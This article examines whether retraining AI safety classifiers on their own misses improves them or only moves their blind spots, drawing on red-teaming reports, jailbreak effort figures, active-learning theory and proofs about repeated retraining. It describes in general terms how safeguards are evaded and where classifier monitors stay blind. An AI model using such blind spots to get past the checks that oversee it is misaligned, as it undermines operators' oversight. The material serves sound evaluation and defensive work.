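# Does retraining a safety classifier on its own misses make it generalise, or only move its blind spot?

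## What retraining on misses involves and how its success can be tested

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels content as harmful or acceptable, so that an operator can block harmful items or send them to a human reviewer. Social media companies run these classifiers on posts, and AI companies run them on users' requests to a chatbot and on the chatbot's answers. All of them miss some harmful items, and the usual remedy is to add those misses to the training data and train the classifier again. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Sangfor has updated its commercial guard model in this way since April 2026. It is unclear whether retraining makes a classifier better at catching harm in general, or closes only the gap that somebody found while other gaps stay open or new ones appear.

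### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which an item counts as harmful. Guard models built from language models answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", but they also yield a score. *TWGuard* (2026), for example, derives one from the probability that the model assigns to the first word of its answer.

The threshold determines two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier misses, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms, without any retraining. Anthropic made this trade openly with Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its classifiers to flag even requests that were probably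 benign, and called the extra coverage a "safety margin". Two months later it made the opposite change in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

Researchers often compress both kinds of error into the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags):

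F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, given here on a scale of 0 to 100, is high only when precision and recall are both high, but it does not show which way a classifier errs. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested a range of models on the same set of roughly 1,400 items, about half of them harmful. Two models had similar F1 scores, 85.3 and 86.3, averaged over the harmful and acceptable classes. The lower-scoring one, gpt-5.4-mini, missed 19.4% of harmful items and flagged 9.7% of acceptable ones, while Qwen2.5-32B missed 8.7% and flagged 18.6%. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, and Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that a platform reporting only a summary score would hide whether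 it removes too much or too little.

Which error matters more depends on how common harm is and what a miss costs. Hu writes the expected cost per item as

R = (1 − π) × FPR + π × λ × FNR

where FPR and FNR are the two error rates, π is the share of items that are harmful, and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Take π at 5%. With λ at 1, a model called OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54.1% of harmful items but flags only 9.8% of acceptable ones, costs 0.12 per item against 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B. With λ at 10 the order reverses, 0.36 against 0.22.

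A retrained classifier may miss less simply because it flags more of everything. Anyone comparing it with the old version therefore has to hold the false positive rate fixed, or at least report it alongside the misses. Otherwise the new examples get credit for a change that the operator could have made by lowering the threshold.

### One round of retraining

A round of retraining starts when people or automated tools find misses. Reviewers then label the items, since a submitted "miss" may turn out to be borderline or harmless. The developers add the confirmed misses to the training data, often with acceptable items on the same topic or in the same style, because a classifier given only the harmful ones may start to flag harmless items on that topic too. They retrain the classifier and deploy the new version, and the search for misses begins again.

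Developers can retrain a classifier on all the data they have collected, or they can continue training the current version on only the new material. Full retraining takes a lot of computation when new data arrive in large volumes. Malware detection has faced this problem for longer, and Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) note in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that one institute observes about 450,000 new malicious samples a day. Training only on recent data takes less computation but often degrades performance on older data, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

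The Fable 5 episode is an example of one round of retraining, as seen from outside the company. Days after the model's release, the US government received a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour, and by the end of June it blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show what effect the new classifier had on techniques that nobody had reported.

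In every version of the loop, retraining can only use the misses that reach the developers, and every channel that brings them in has gaps. User reports are a poor channel on their own. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, who work on content safety at Pinterest, point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) that people under-report many harms, that some users do not report content they went looking for, and that rare categories produce too few reports to track. On Pinterest, the measured amount of violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Red teams, people or programs employed to find a system's failures before hostile users do, fill part of the gap. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one at the AI Security Institute, a British government body,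 which passes its findings to the companies, who try to fix the problems and report back. But a red team finds only the failures its members think to test for. Automating the search leaves a similar problem. Ming and colleagues observe that if a second classifier looks for the gaps, an attack that it also misses never surfaces.

The collected misses are therefore a non-random sample of what gets past the classifier, shaped partly by its behaviour and partly by the habits of whoever was looking for them.

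### Local repair, transfer and displacement

Harmful inputs can be grouped into attack families, which share a technique or a topic. Suppose a classifier faces three families, A, B and C, and misses 40, 30 and 5 of every 100 inputs respectively. A red team finds the classifier's weakness on A, and the developers retrain it on examples from A alone. Misses on A fall to 2 per 100, but the effect on B and C can vary widely.

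| | Misses per 100 in A | in B | in C | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 40 | 30 | 5 | 25% |
| Local repair | 2 | 29 | 5 | 12% |
| Transfer | 2 | 10 | 4 | 5.3% |
| Displacement | 2 | 29 | 25 | 18.7% |

Local repair means that retraining fixes misses in the family the red team found and leaves the other families roughly unchanged. Transfer means that training on A also reduces misses in families absent from the new data, here mainly B. Displacement means that retraining creates misses on inputs the earlier classifier caught, as in C, where the miss rate rises fivefold.

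The overall rate falls in every case, so a developer who watches only that number will record a success even when the blind spot has partly moved. The size of the fall doesn't identify the outcome either, because outcomes can mix. If B improved to 10% while C worsened to 25%, the overall rate would be 12.3%, almost the same as under local repair alone.

### Five tests

The simplest check is to test the new version on unseen items from family A. Good results show that the classifier has not merely memorised its training examples, but they don't measure its performance on B and C. This test would give the same result, 2 misses per 100, in all three cases in the table above. It can also overstate how well the classifier handles A, because items from one source share incidental features of format and wording, and a classifier can rely on those instead of whatever makes the items harmful.

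In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much performance drops on datasets left out of training, using 18 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts and simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. On unseen items from the training datasets, the AUC (the probability that a random malicious item scores higher than a random benign one) was 0.997. When Fomin left out a whole dataset and tested on it, pooling the results over all datasets, the AUC was 0.912. Several of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could label their items correctly just by recognising the source, and a separate classifier identified an item's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

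The corresponding test for transfer leaves out whole families. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) applies it to a classifier that detects covert training of AI models from hardware measurements. Five rounds of attack and retraining produced a catalogue of 20 families of evasion. For each family, the researchers trained the classifier on ordinary data plus all the other families, then tested it on the one left out. Developers could judge a particular round of retraining by running the left-out families through the classifier before and after it. A fall in B from 30 to 10 would count as transfer, but a fall to only 29 would not.

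Results depend heavily on how different the families are. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an average recall of 99.98% on left-out families, with no false positives, in sharp contrast to Fomin's drop. But all four of its families are ways of extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions, and this shared aim may be why training on three of them worked so well for the fourth. Once a later round adds family B to the training data, B can no longer serve as a left-out family. The test also never covers a family that nobody has catalogued.

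Displacement concerns individual items, and neither of these tests deals with it properly. To test for it, developers can use the replay test, which runs misses found against one version of the classifier on its earlier and later versions. If version 4 also missed an item that version 5 misses, the gap existed before the update and has only now been found. If version 4 caught the item, the update opened the gap. Running the same item on version 6 shows whether the next repair worked, and running it on version 7 shows whether the repair lasted.

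Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. Ghiani and colleagues counted such flips in Android malware detectors and found that up to 3–6% of malware that had been caught before an update was missed after it, even when average performance improved. The change in the error rate equals losses minus gains, so it doesn't show how many of each there were. In family C, a rise from 5 misses to 25 could mean 20 new misses and no gains, or 25 new misses with all 5 old ones repaired. A family whose rate stays at 5 may have an entirely different set of misses. Published flip rates use different denominators. Yan, Ghiani and their colleagues divide by all items, whereas *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the items that the old model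 got right, which doubles the figure if the old model caught only half.

A replay test needs a control, because retraining can change which examples a classifier gets wrong even when the data stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. A fair test would retrain the old classifier on its old data, count how many results change, and attribute only changes beyond that number to the new examples. The way misses are selected also biases the comparison. Misses found by attacking version 5 are all failures of version 5, so version 4 will tend to look better on them even if the two versions are equally good. Replaying version 4's misses on version 5 as well gives some idea of how large this bias is.

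Another test is to give a fresh attacker the retrained classifier and measure how much time or how many attempts they need to find a miss. The attacker is not limited to a catalogue of attack families. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as from minutes to several hours. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The two models compared were different and had different safeguards, so the 40-fold figure does not isolate the effect of retraining a classifier.

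Effort also varies a great deal with what the attacker wants. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about ten minutes for some kinds of request, because companies have concentrated on protecting against a subset of misuse, and at anything from 30 minutes to five hours across providers. Comparisons between classifier versions need careful design. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) assigned each hired attacker to a random classifier each day, without saying which, so that each classifier would face roughly the same amount of effort. Even then, a longer search shows only that misses have become harder for these attackers to find with these tools, which local repair can achieve by blocking the easiest method of attack.

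Only a random audit of traffic weighs the families by how often they occur. Reviewers label a random sample of all traffic, including what the classifier let through, and estimate the miss rate from it. The weights can reverse the conclusion about whether retraining helped. The table gave each family an equal share of the harmful traffic. If A made up 90% of it and B and C 5% each, the retraining in the displacement row would cut the overall miss rate from about 38% to 4.5%. If C made up 80% and A and B 10% each, the same retraining would raise the rate from 11% to 23%.

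The difficulty is that finding even a few misses in a random sample takes many labels. If one item in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier misses a tenth of those, 10,000 labels will turn up one miss on average. Ziegler and colleagues labelled 100,033 random text snippets, of which 2,447 were harmful, and the best and worst of their four classifiers missed 2 and 3 of them. Wei and colleagues recommend grouping traffic by classifier score and sampling the groups at different rates. Pinterest's daily audit, which Dobi and colleagues describe, is more likely to draw items with more views or a higher risk score, and corrects for the unequal chances in its estimate. Misses often have low scores, so the formula that sets the probabilities adds a small constant to give every item some chance of being drawn. When a low-scoring item is drawn, it carries a large weight in the estimate, which widens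 the margin of error.

When harmful items are rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can distort an audit. If one item in 1,000 is harmful and the labeller wrongly flags one in 1,000 acceptable items, about half of the items labelled harmful will actually be acceptable. An audit also covers only what people are sending now, so it will miss any attack family that no hostile user has tried yet.

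## What active learning theory says about choosing examples by the classifier's own behaviour

In active learning, a classifier's current behaviour determines which examples people label next. Researchers developed it to reduce labelling, while developers retrain on misses to fix failures, but both practices cause sampling bias. The training set fills with examples that were difficult for the classifier, or that somebody caught it getting wrong, and stops resembling the traffic the classifier will receive. As a result, the classifier can keep missing a whole group of harmful items, however many new labels are added.

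### Uncertainty sampling

The most common form of active learning is uncertainty sampling. People first label a few random items from a large unlabelled pool. The algorithm fits a classifier to those labels, then selects the item whose predicted label is least certain, usually the one closest to the decision boundary, for people to label next. It then refits the classifier and repeats the process. Applied to a safety classifier, this method would send reviewers the items that score just above or below the threshold.

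Choosing which items to label can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* (2011) gives the example of items spread along a line, with every item to the right of some unknown point positive and every item to the left negative. A learner can find that point by binary search, labelling the middle item first, then the middle item of whichever half contains the point, and so on. Reaching an error rate of ε takes roughly 1/ε labels if the items are chosen at random, but only about log₂(1/ε) if they are chosen by binary search, so 20 labels on well-chosen items can achieve about the same error rate as a million on randomly chosen ones.

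Another of Dasgupta's examples shows how the method fails. The data lie in four groups along a line, and the classifier must again be a single cut-off, with everything to its right counted as positive. If positive means harmful, the example looks like this:

| Group, from left to right | Share of data | True label | Cut-off in the middle of group 3 | Cut-off between groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
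| 1 | 45% | acceptable | correct | correct |
| 2 | 5% | harmful | all missed | correct |
| 3 | 5% | left half acceptable, right half harmful | correct | left half wrongly flagged |
| 4 | 45% | harmful | correct | correct |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

A small random starting sample will probably come mostly or entirely from the two large groups. A sample of ten, for instance, has a 60% chance of containing nothing from group 2. A cut-off fitted to the large groups falls about midway between them, inside group 3. The item nearest the cut-off is then also in group 3, and so is every item the learner selects afterwards. The new labels move the cut-off within group 3 until it settles at the 5% solution. The better cut-off has half the error, but the learner never reaches it, however many labels it gets, because it never selects items from group 2. Random labelling would eventually find the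 better cut-off.

The totals understate the difference for a safety classifier. The cut-off that uncertainty sampling finds misses about 9.5% of harmful items, all of them from one group. The better cut-off misses none and wrongly flags about 5% of acceptable items.

Some of this error comes from using a single cut-off, since a more flexible classifier could get groups 2 and 3 both right. But a flexible classifier would still need labels from group 2, and uncertainty sampling would not request any if the classifier was confident about that group. The remedy Dasgupta describes is to keep every cut-off that remains plausible and request a label for any item they classify differently. If the learner starts with labels from only the two large groups, every cut-off between them is plausible. These cut-offs classify group 2 differently, so the learner requests a label from it. Keeping every plausible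 classifier is practical for cut-offs on a line but not for a large neural network. A committee of several trained models can replace the full set, but it will miss any group that all its models classify the same way.

### The missed cluster

In text classification this failure is called the missed cluster effect. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen say active learning quickly finds the boundary between relevant and irrelevant documents but is liable to miss entire clusters of relevant ones. If a classifier confidently scores an attack family as safe, none of the family's items look uncertain, so reviewers never see them and no new labels correct the low scores. In an earlier paper, Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006) gave evidence that no general and efficient method exists for reducing the bias or for telling which classes a learner has learned.

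Hassan and Alikhani (2023), in *D-CALM*, found a milder version in hate speech data labelled by the group each item attacks. After one round, uncertainty sampling had selected, on average, more than 25 items aimed at Jews and fewer than five aimed at people of colour. Their own method groups similar unlabelled texts into clusters, estimates the classifier's accuracy in each cluster from a separate labelled set, and selects more items for labelling from clusters with more errors. This doubled the number of selected items aimed at people of colour, and with the language model BERT the method beat plain uncertainty sampling in 32 of 40 comparisons across eight datasets. However, a cluster with no errors in the separate labelled set gets no new labels, so an attack family absent from that set can still go unnoticed.

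A simpler remedy is to choose at random but favour uncertain items, so that every item keeps some chance of selection. Raj and Bach (2021), in *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, use the probability

p = 1 / (1 + μ|s|)

where s is the classifier's score, measured from its boundary, and μ is a constant that the user sets. The probability shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident but never reaches zero. They prove that this learner converges on a correct classifier if a straight boundary can separate the two classes.

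*On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (Jethava, 2019) tested a similar rule on 22 datasets, starting each time from a labelled set with an artificial class balance. On one dataset, strict uncertainty sampling, which always takes the most uncertain items, gave 55.4% accuracy, against 69.5% for random selection and 69.4% for the weighted rule. Strict uncertainty sampling beat the weighted rule on 13 of the 22 datasets, but always by less than one percentage point. Keeping some randomness therefore reduced accuracy only slightly where it did so, and occasionally prevented a large drop.

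Jethava also proves that the weighted rule will eventually draw an item from any hidden pocket of errors, but this can take many labels. If the pocket makes up 1% of the pool, random selection needs about 300 labels for a 95% chance of drawing from it at least once. If the classifier's confidence makes the weighted rule a tenth as likely to select from the pocket, that rule needs about 3,000. The proof also assumes that one labelled example repairs the whole pocket, which is optimistic for an attack family with many variations.

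### Confident misses

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) distinguishes a model's "known unknowns", the items it is unsure about, from its "unknown unknowns", the items it gets wrong while confident. Uncertainty sampling selects known unknowns for review, so reviewers are less likely to see the unknown unknowns.

Their example is a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which make up fewer than one in 1,000 pages. Even if the classifier missed 5% of those, a random check would find only about one miss in 20,000 pages. The researchers instead paid people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find pages that the classifier got wrong. The bonus, up to 50 cents a page, rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. In an early version, people mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had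 flagged, because those were easier to find, so the researchers made the search for misses a separate task.

In the final version, 27% of the pages submitted against the hate speech classifier were errors, compared with 9% in the usual check, a sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. For an adult content classifier, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that people found, the classifier had been fully confident that the page was harmless.

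The researchers then checked whether the submitted cases were isolated oddities. A new model trained on some of them did well on the rest, which suggests that they came from coherent areas that the original classifier had overlooked. The same model did poorly on the cases from the evenly spread sample, and a model trained on that sample did poorly on the submitted cases. One would expect this if retraining on either set fixed only errors similar to those in that set. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not retrain the original classifier on either set and measure the result. They warned that adding too many large errors to the training data could badly damage a model. They also pointed to the success of boosting, which gives extra weight to a model's errors, although there is a proof that repeated retraining on errors can stop helping.

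Finding confident misses requires information beyond the classifier's own scores. People can supply it by thinking of kinds of harm that the developers did not consider, or by searching for them. Levonian and Lee's *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* found in a simulation that letting users search for positive documents helped to get a classifier started without harming its performance on new data, particularly when positives were rare. A detector retrained on its own labels lacks this outside information, and its confident misses return to the training data as examples of safe content.

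### Correcting the bias with importance weights

If the developers know how likely each item was to reach a reviewer, they can correct for the selection. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, give each incoming item x a probability p(x) of being labelled, higher for items that look informative, and then let chance decide. An item that a reviewer labels counts 1/p(x) times, both in training and in the estimate of the error rate:

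estimated error rate = (1/T) × Σ [Q(x) / p(x)] × loss(x)

Here T is the number of items that have arrived, labelled or not. Q(x) is 1 if a reviewer labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and loss(x) is 1 if the classifier got the item wrong and 0 otherwise.

The estimate is unbiased because each item the classifier gets wrong adds 1 to the sum on average, just as it would if reviewers labelled everything. A reviewer labels the item with probability p(x), in which case it adds 1/p(x). Otherwise it adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore p(x) × 1/p(x) = 1, however unequal the probabilities are across items.

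The weighting correction fails only if p(x), the probability of choosing item x, is zero, because no weight can make up for an item that is never chosen. Always choosing the most uncertain item gives most of the pool a probability of zero. Pinterest's audit uses the same kind of correction and avoids this problem.

Very small probabilities cause a different problem, high variance. A misclassified item's contribution has a variance of 1/p(x) − 1, which is 1 when the item has an even chance of review and 99 when the chance is one in 100. An estimate that relies on a few heavily weighted items can be right on average and still far off in a particular audit. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that their learner converges on the best available classifier as long as p(x) stays above some fixed minimum. But in the worst case, the number of examples it needs grows with the inverse square of that minimum,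 and much of their paper is about choosing probabilities that avoid this.

*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correction is exact because the algorithm selects examples at random, with probabilities it sets itself. For red-team finds and user reports, nobody knows the selection probabilities, and a red team had zero probability of finding any family of misses it never thought of. Developers can train on these examples, but they cannot reweight them to estimate how much harm the classifier misses overall.

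### A worked audit

Suppose a classifier passes 100,000 messages in a day. Of these, 2,000 score just below the threshold and 98,000 score well below it. Reviewers read 1,000 messages chosen at random from each group.

| | Near the threshold | Well below it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages passed | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Messages reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of review | 1 in 2 | 1 in 98 |
| Misses found | 60 | 4 |
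| Estimated misses in the group | 60 × 2 = 120 | 4 × 98 = 392 |

Of the 64 misses the reviewers found, 60 (94%) lay near the threshold. But of the estimated 512 misses in the day's traffic, 392 (about 77%) lay far from it. A team that looked only at the misses its reviewers found would conclude that its classifier fails mainly on borderline cases, when most of the failures are confident ones.

The estimate of 392 is very rough because it rests on only four misses found in 1,000 messages. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.11% to 1.02%, or about 107 to 1,000 misses among the 98,000 messages. With the other group held at 120, the share of misses far from the threshold could be anywhere from 47% to 89%. A single labelling mistake among the four would change the estimate by 98. Reading 4,000 low-scoring messages instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval to roughly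 220 to 640 misses, if misses turned up at the same rate.

The two groups also need different fixes. The operator could catch all 120 near misses without retraining by lowering the threshold to include the 2,000 messages, which would add about 1,880 false alarms. Catching the confident misses the same way would mean flagging nearly every message.

Adding the 64 misses to the training data as they stand would distort it in two ways. Almost all the new examples would come from the borderline group, which accounts for less than a quarter of all misses. They would also all be harmful, although 94% of the messages in that group are acceptable, because the 940 acceptable messages that reviewers read there would be left out. Importance weights would correct the proportions but add no information. The four confident misses would carry 77% of the weight given to misses, and the classifier could memorise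 them. Those four may be most useful for showing developers where to look for more examples.

### When the bias helps or does little harm

Sampling bias does not always make a classifier worse. Lewis and Gale, who introduced uncertainty sampling, found in a 1994 experiment that for six of ten categories, classifiers trained on 999 examples selected this way did better on average than classifiers trained on all 319,463. Mussmann and Liang (2018) offer an explanation in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*. Developers want to minimise the number of errors, but that number is hard to optimise directly, so training minimises a smoother penalty that also depends on how far each item lies from the classifier's decision boundary. A small shift in the boundary changes the classifier's answer only for items close to it. Uncertainty sampling trains on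 those items, so it approximately minimises the number of errors rather than the smoother penalty.

However, this kind of search can get stuck in a poor solution. Mussmann and Liang built an artificial dataset from four clusters of different sizes and used a classifier that separated the classes with a straight line. Uncertainty sampling had a final error rate of about 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on which two examples it started with, while random sampling reached about 20%. On most of 22 real datasets, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than random sampling for most sizes of starting set. Larger starting sets reduced both the average error and the variation between runs.

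In the artificial example, each of the four solutions gets one cluster wrong. The best one has an error of only 10% because the cluster it gets wrong is the smallest. By Mussmann and Liang's measure this is a success, but a safety team would disagree if the smallest cluster were a rare and dangerous attack family.

Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019) present stronger evidence against the pessimistic view in *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*. In 2,304 experiments on eight large text datasets, they found that uncertainty sampling with FastText.zip, a compact text classifier that they treat as a deep model, chose examples almost evenly from all classes. Its selections also depended little on the starting set. On one dataset, runs with different starting sets shared 79.7% of their selected examples, compared with 81.3% for runs with the same starting set and less than 1% by chance. Selections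 made with Naive Bayes, a simpler method, were much more erratic. The researchers also compared the selections with the examples that define the boundary of a classifier trained on all the data. On four datasets, the selections contained between 45% and 86% of those examples, far more than chance, so they did not leave out large parts of the boundary.

These results apply only partly to safety classifiers. The datasets had equal numbers of examples in each class, whereas harmful messages may be one in 1,000. Balancing the classes also doesn't ensure that every group within a class is represented, so a training set that is half harmful can still lack an entire attack family. Prabhu and colleagues explicitly exclude settings where new kinds of input arrive over time, as they normally do for a deployed filter.

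### Examples chosen by one model and used to train another

Developers often keep a classifier's misses after replacing its underlying model, and they may train the new model on the old one's failures.

Early results suggested that examples chosen by one model may not help train another. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) compared actively chosen data with the same amount of random data on four text classification datasets. When the model that chose the data also trained on them, the chosen data gave better results than random data in 60.9% of cases. When a different type of model trained on them, that fell to 37.5%, so random data was usually at least as good. On a second task, picking out names in text, the chosen data remained useful to other models.

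Later language models gave better results. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) took data chosen by one model and used it to train another, using BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which have similar designs. Of 72 transfers, 40 did better than random data, 15 made no significant difference and 17 did worse. Only five did worse when the comparison excluded the stage before each model had 500 actively chosen labels. The risk was therefore greatest with small amounts of data, and a single round of retraining may have only a few dozen misses.

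Plain uncertainty sampling accounted for 11 of the 17 harmful transfers, while BADGE, a method that looks for items that are uncertain for varied reasons, accounted for two. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that plain uncertainty sampling tends to pick many similar items from one part of the decision boundary at a time, and that models differ more in these local details than in the boundary's overall shape. Misses from a single red-team campaign may have the same weakness if they are all variations on one successful attack.

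## A proof that repeated retraining on errors can stop helping

Retraining on misses may fail because the examples are a biased selection, but it can stop helping even without that bias. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proves this for a model in which the people looking for errors find every kind of error the classifier makes, in the right proportions. This happens because imperfect training lets a new version repeat some of its predecessors' mistakes. The paper studies dynamic benchmarks, which are datasets to which annotators keep adding examples that fool the latest model, but a safety classifier retrained on its errors goes through the same loop.

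### The model

The classifier faces a fixed mix of inputs, here called the traffic, and every input has a correct label. Each round has three steps:

1. Developers fit a classifier to the current training data. Training is imperfect, so the classifier may get up to a share ε of those data wrong.
2. Finders return the full distribution of the classifier's errors on the traffic, both misses and false alarms.
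3. The next training set mixes the original data with the errors of every version so far, for example in equal parts.

Version 3 therefore trains on equal parts original data, errors from version 1 and errors from version 2. Each input then gets the label that the majority of versions assign to it.

If the original data resemble the traffic, training on them alone gives an error rate of about ε. Further rounds are meant to bring the error rate well below ε, because the remaining errors may include the inputs that matter most.

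### Perfect training

Suppose first that ε is zero, so each version gets everything in its training data right. That data includes all the errors of earlier versions, so no two versions get the same input wrong. A majority vote of three versions is wrong only if at least two of them get the same input wrong, so the vote is always right.

The latest version on its own has no such guarantee. It has corrected every earlier error, but it may fail on inputs that its training data do not cover, including some that earlier versions got right. This displacement can happen in many rounds, but it can't continue at the same scale forever, because no two versions fail on the same input. For instance, at most 20 versions can have an error rate above 5%.

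### Three rounds of imperfect training

With imperfect training, versions can share errors, but three rounds still limit the overlap. If the original data match the traffic, version 1 misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the traffic. Half of version 2's training data are version 1's errors, so version 2 repeats at most a fraction 2ε of those errors, even if all its mistakes fall in that half. By the same reasoning, version 3 misclassifies at most a fraction 3ε of each third of its training data.

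The vote fails only where two versions fail together, so its error rate is at most the sum of three overlaps:

- versions 1 and 2: ε × 2ε = 2ε²
- versions 1 and 3: ε × 3ε = 3ε²
- versions 2 and 3: 2ε × 3ε = 6ε²

The total is 11ε², which guarantees an error rate of at most 2.75% when ε is 5% and 0.11% when ε is 1%.

If the original data differ from the traffic, the bound rises by 8εd. Any two classifiers that the training method could produce may disagree at different rates on the original data and on the traffic, and d is the largest difference between those two rates for any such pair. If the original data lack an attack family that makes up 10% of traffic, d will be at least 0.1 for a flexible classifier, which raises the bound from 2.75% to at least 6.75%.

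### Why more rounds may not help

For any number of rounds, three or more, Shirali and colleagues constructed a case in which the vote's error rate is at least ε²/8. If ε is 5%, this minimum is about 0.03%, or 3,125 errors in ten million inputs. The minimum holds no matter how the developers weight the error sets in the training data or the versions in the vote.

In a numerical example of the construction, the traffic consists of 3,200 equally common inputs and ε is 5%. Each of the first 40 versions gets 40 inputs wrong. One of these inputs is the same for every version, and no other version gets the remaining 39 wrong.

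Each new version trains on all the earlier errors, but the shared input makes up only 2.5% of each error set. A version that gets the shared input wrong and the rest of those sets right is therefore well within its 5% allowance. Adding more error sets doesn't change this, because the shared input is still 2.5% of each. All 40 versions get the shared input wrong, so the vote is wrong on it too. That is one error in 3,200 inputs, which is the 0.03% floor.

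From version 41 onwards, old mistakes can return in full. The training data then contain 40 error sets, so at least one set makes up no more than 2.5% of the total. A new version can get all of that set wrong, along with the shared input in the other sets, and still stay within the 5% error limit. Version 41 could therefore be an exact copy of version 1. A replay test would show 39 of version 1's 40 errors fixed in versions 2 to 40 and then back in version 41. This is a form of catastrophic forgetting, although the old errors never left the training data. They became too small a share of it for training to guarantee that the classifier would still get them right.

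Shirali and colleagues conclude that there is no provable benefit beyond three rounds. That is true of how the error scales with ε, since both bounds are proportional to ε². But 11ε² is 88 times ε²/8, so the two theorems don't rule out later rounds reducing errors considerably.

### Random labels

The results so far assume that some classifier could get every label right. But reviewers disagree about borderline content, and Shirali and colleagues model this by assigning random labels to a share δ of the traffic. No classifier can do better than chance on those items, so they keep appearing among the errors.

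Suppose δ is 10% and ε is 5%. Version 1 gets half of the randomly labelled items wrong, which is 5% of the traffic. Its errors on clear items make up at most another 5%, so at least half of its errors are randomly labelled. The next training set is half original data, of which 10% has random labels, and half errors, of which at least 50% have random labels. At least 30% of the new set therefore has random labels, three times the original share.

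Better training makes this worse. With ε at 1%, clear items account for at most a sixth of the errors, and at least 47% of the next training set has random labels. By the theorem, if δ is larger than ε, the randomly labelled items keep a substantial share of the training data for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. Classifiers trained on this data may do unexpectedly badly on the clear items.

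Developers could have several people label each reported miss and leave out any they disagree about. This would reduce the problem but also remove borderline examples the classifier may need.

### A nested design

Shirali and colleagues also found a design with a lower error rate in theory. Developers run three rounds and combine the resulting classifiers into a vote. They add that vote's errors to the training data for another three rounds, which produce a second vote. They then run a third set of three rounds with the errors of both votes in the training data. The final answer is the majority of the three votes, so the design requires nine classifiers.

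This brings the error down to the order of ε³, but the constant in the proof is large:

| | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds: error at most 11ε² | 2.75% | 0.11% |
| Any number of simple rounds: worst case at least ε²/8 | 0.031% | 0.00125% |
| Nested design: error at most 543ε³ | 6.8% | 0.054% |
| Nested design: worst case at least ε³/2 | 0.006% | 0.00005% |

These figures assume that the original data match the traffic. When ε is 5%, the nested design's guarantee is worse than a single classifier's. It is better than the three-round guarantee only when ε is below about 2%. Shirali and colleagues point out that the design makes data collection much more complicated and deeper nesting may be impractical.

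### Simulations

A worst case may never occur in practice, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images, and on 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. They first trained a small neural network on each dataset and kept only the items it got right, so that a network of that design could get every remaining item right. They then ran the loop 100 times on the images and 50 times on the sentences, each from a different random starting point, and increased the weight of items that earlier versions had got wrong.

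The vote's error rate levelled off above zero on both datasets. On the images, runs that were doing badly tended to keep doing badly despite extra rounds.

The researchers also checked whether bad runs resembled their construction, in which the errors that versions share are also errors of the vote. They measured this resemblance after four rounds on the images and six on the sentences, and its correlation with the vote's final error rate was 0.46 on the images and 0.68 on the sentences. The vote's error rate at those points did not significantly predict its final error rate. This suggests that shared errors are part of why real runs stall, although a correlation of 0.46 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

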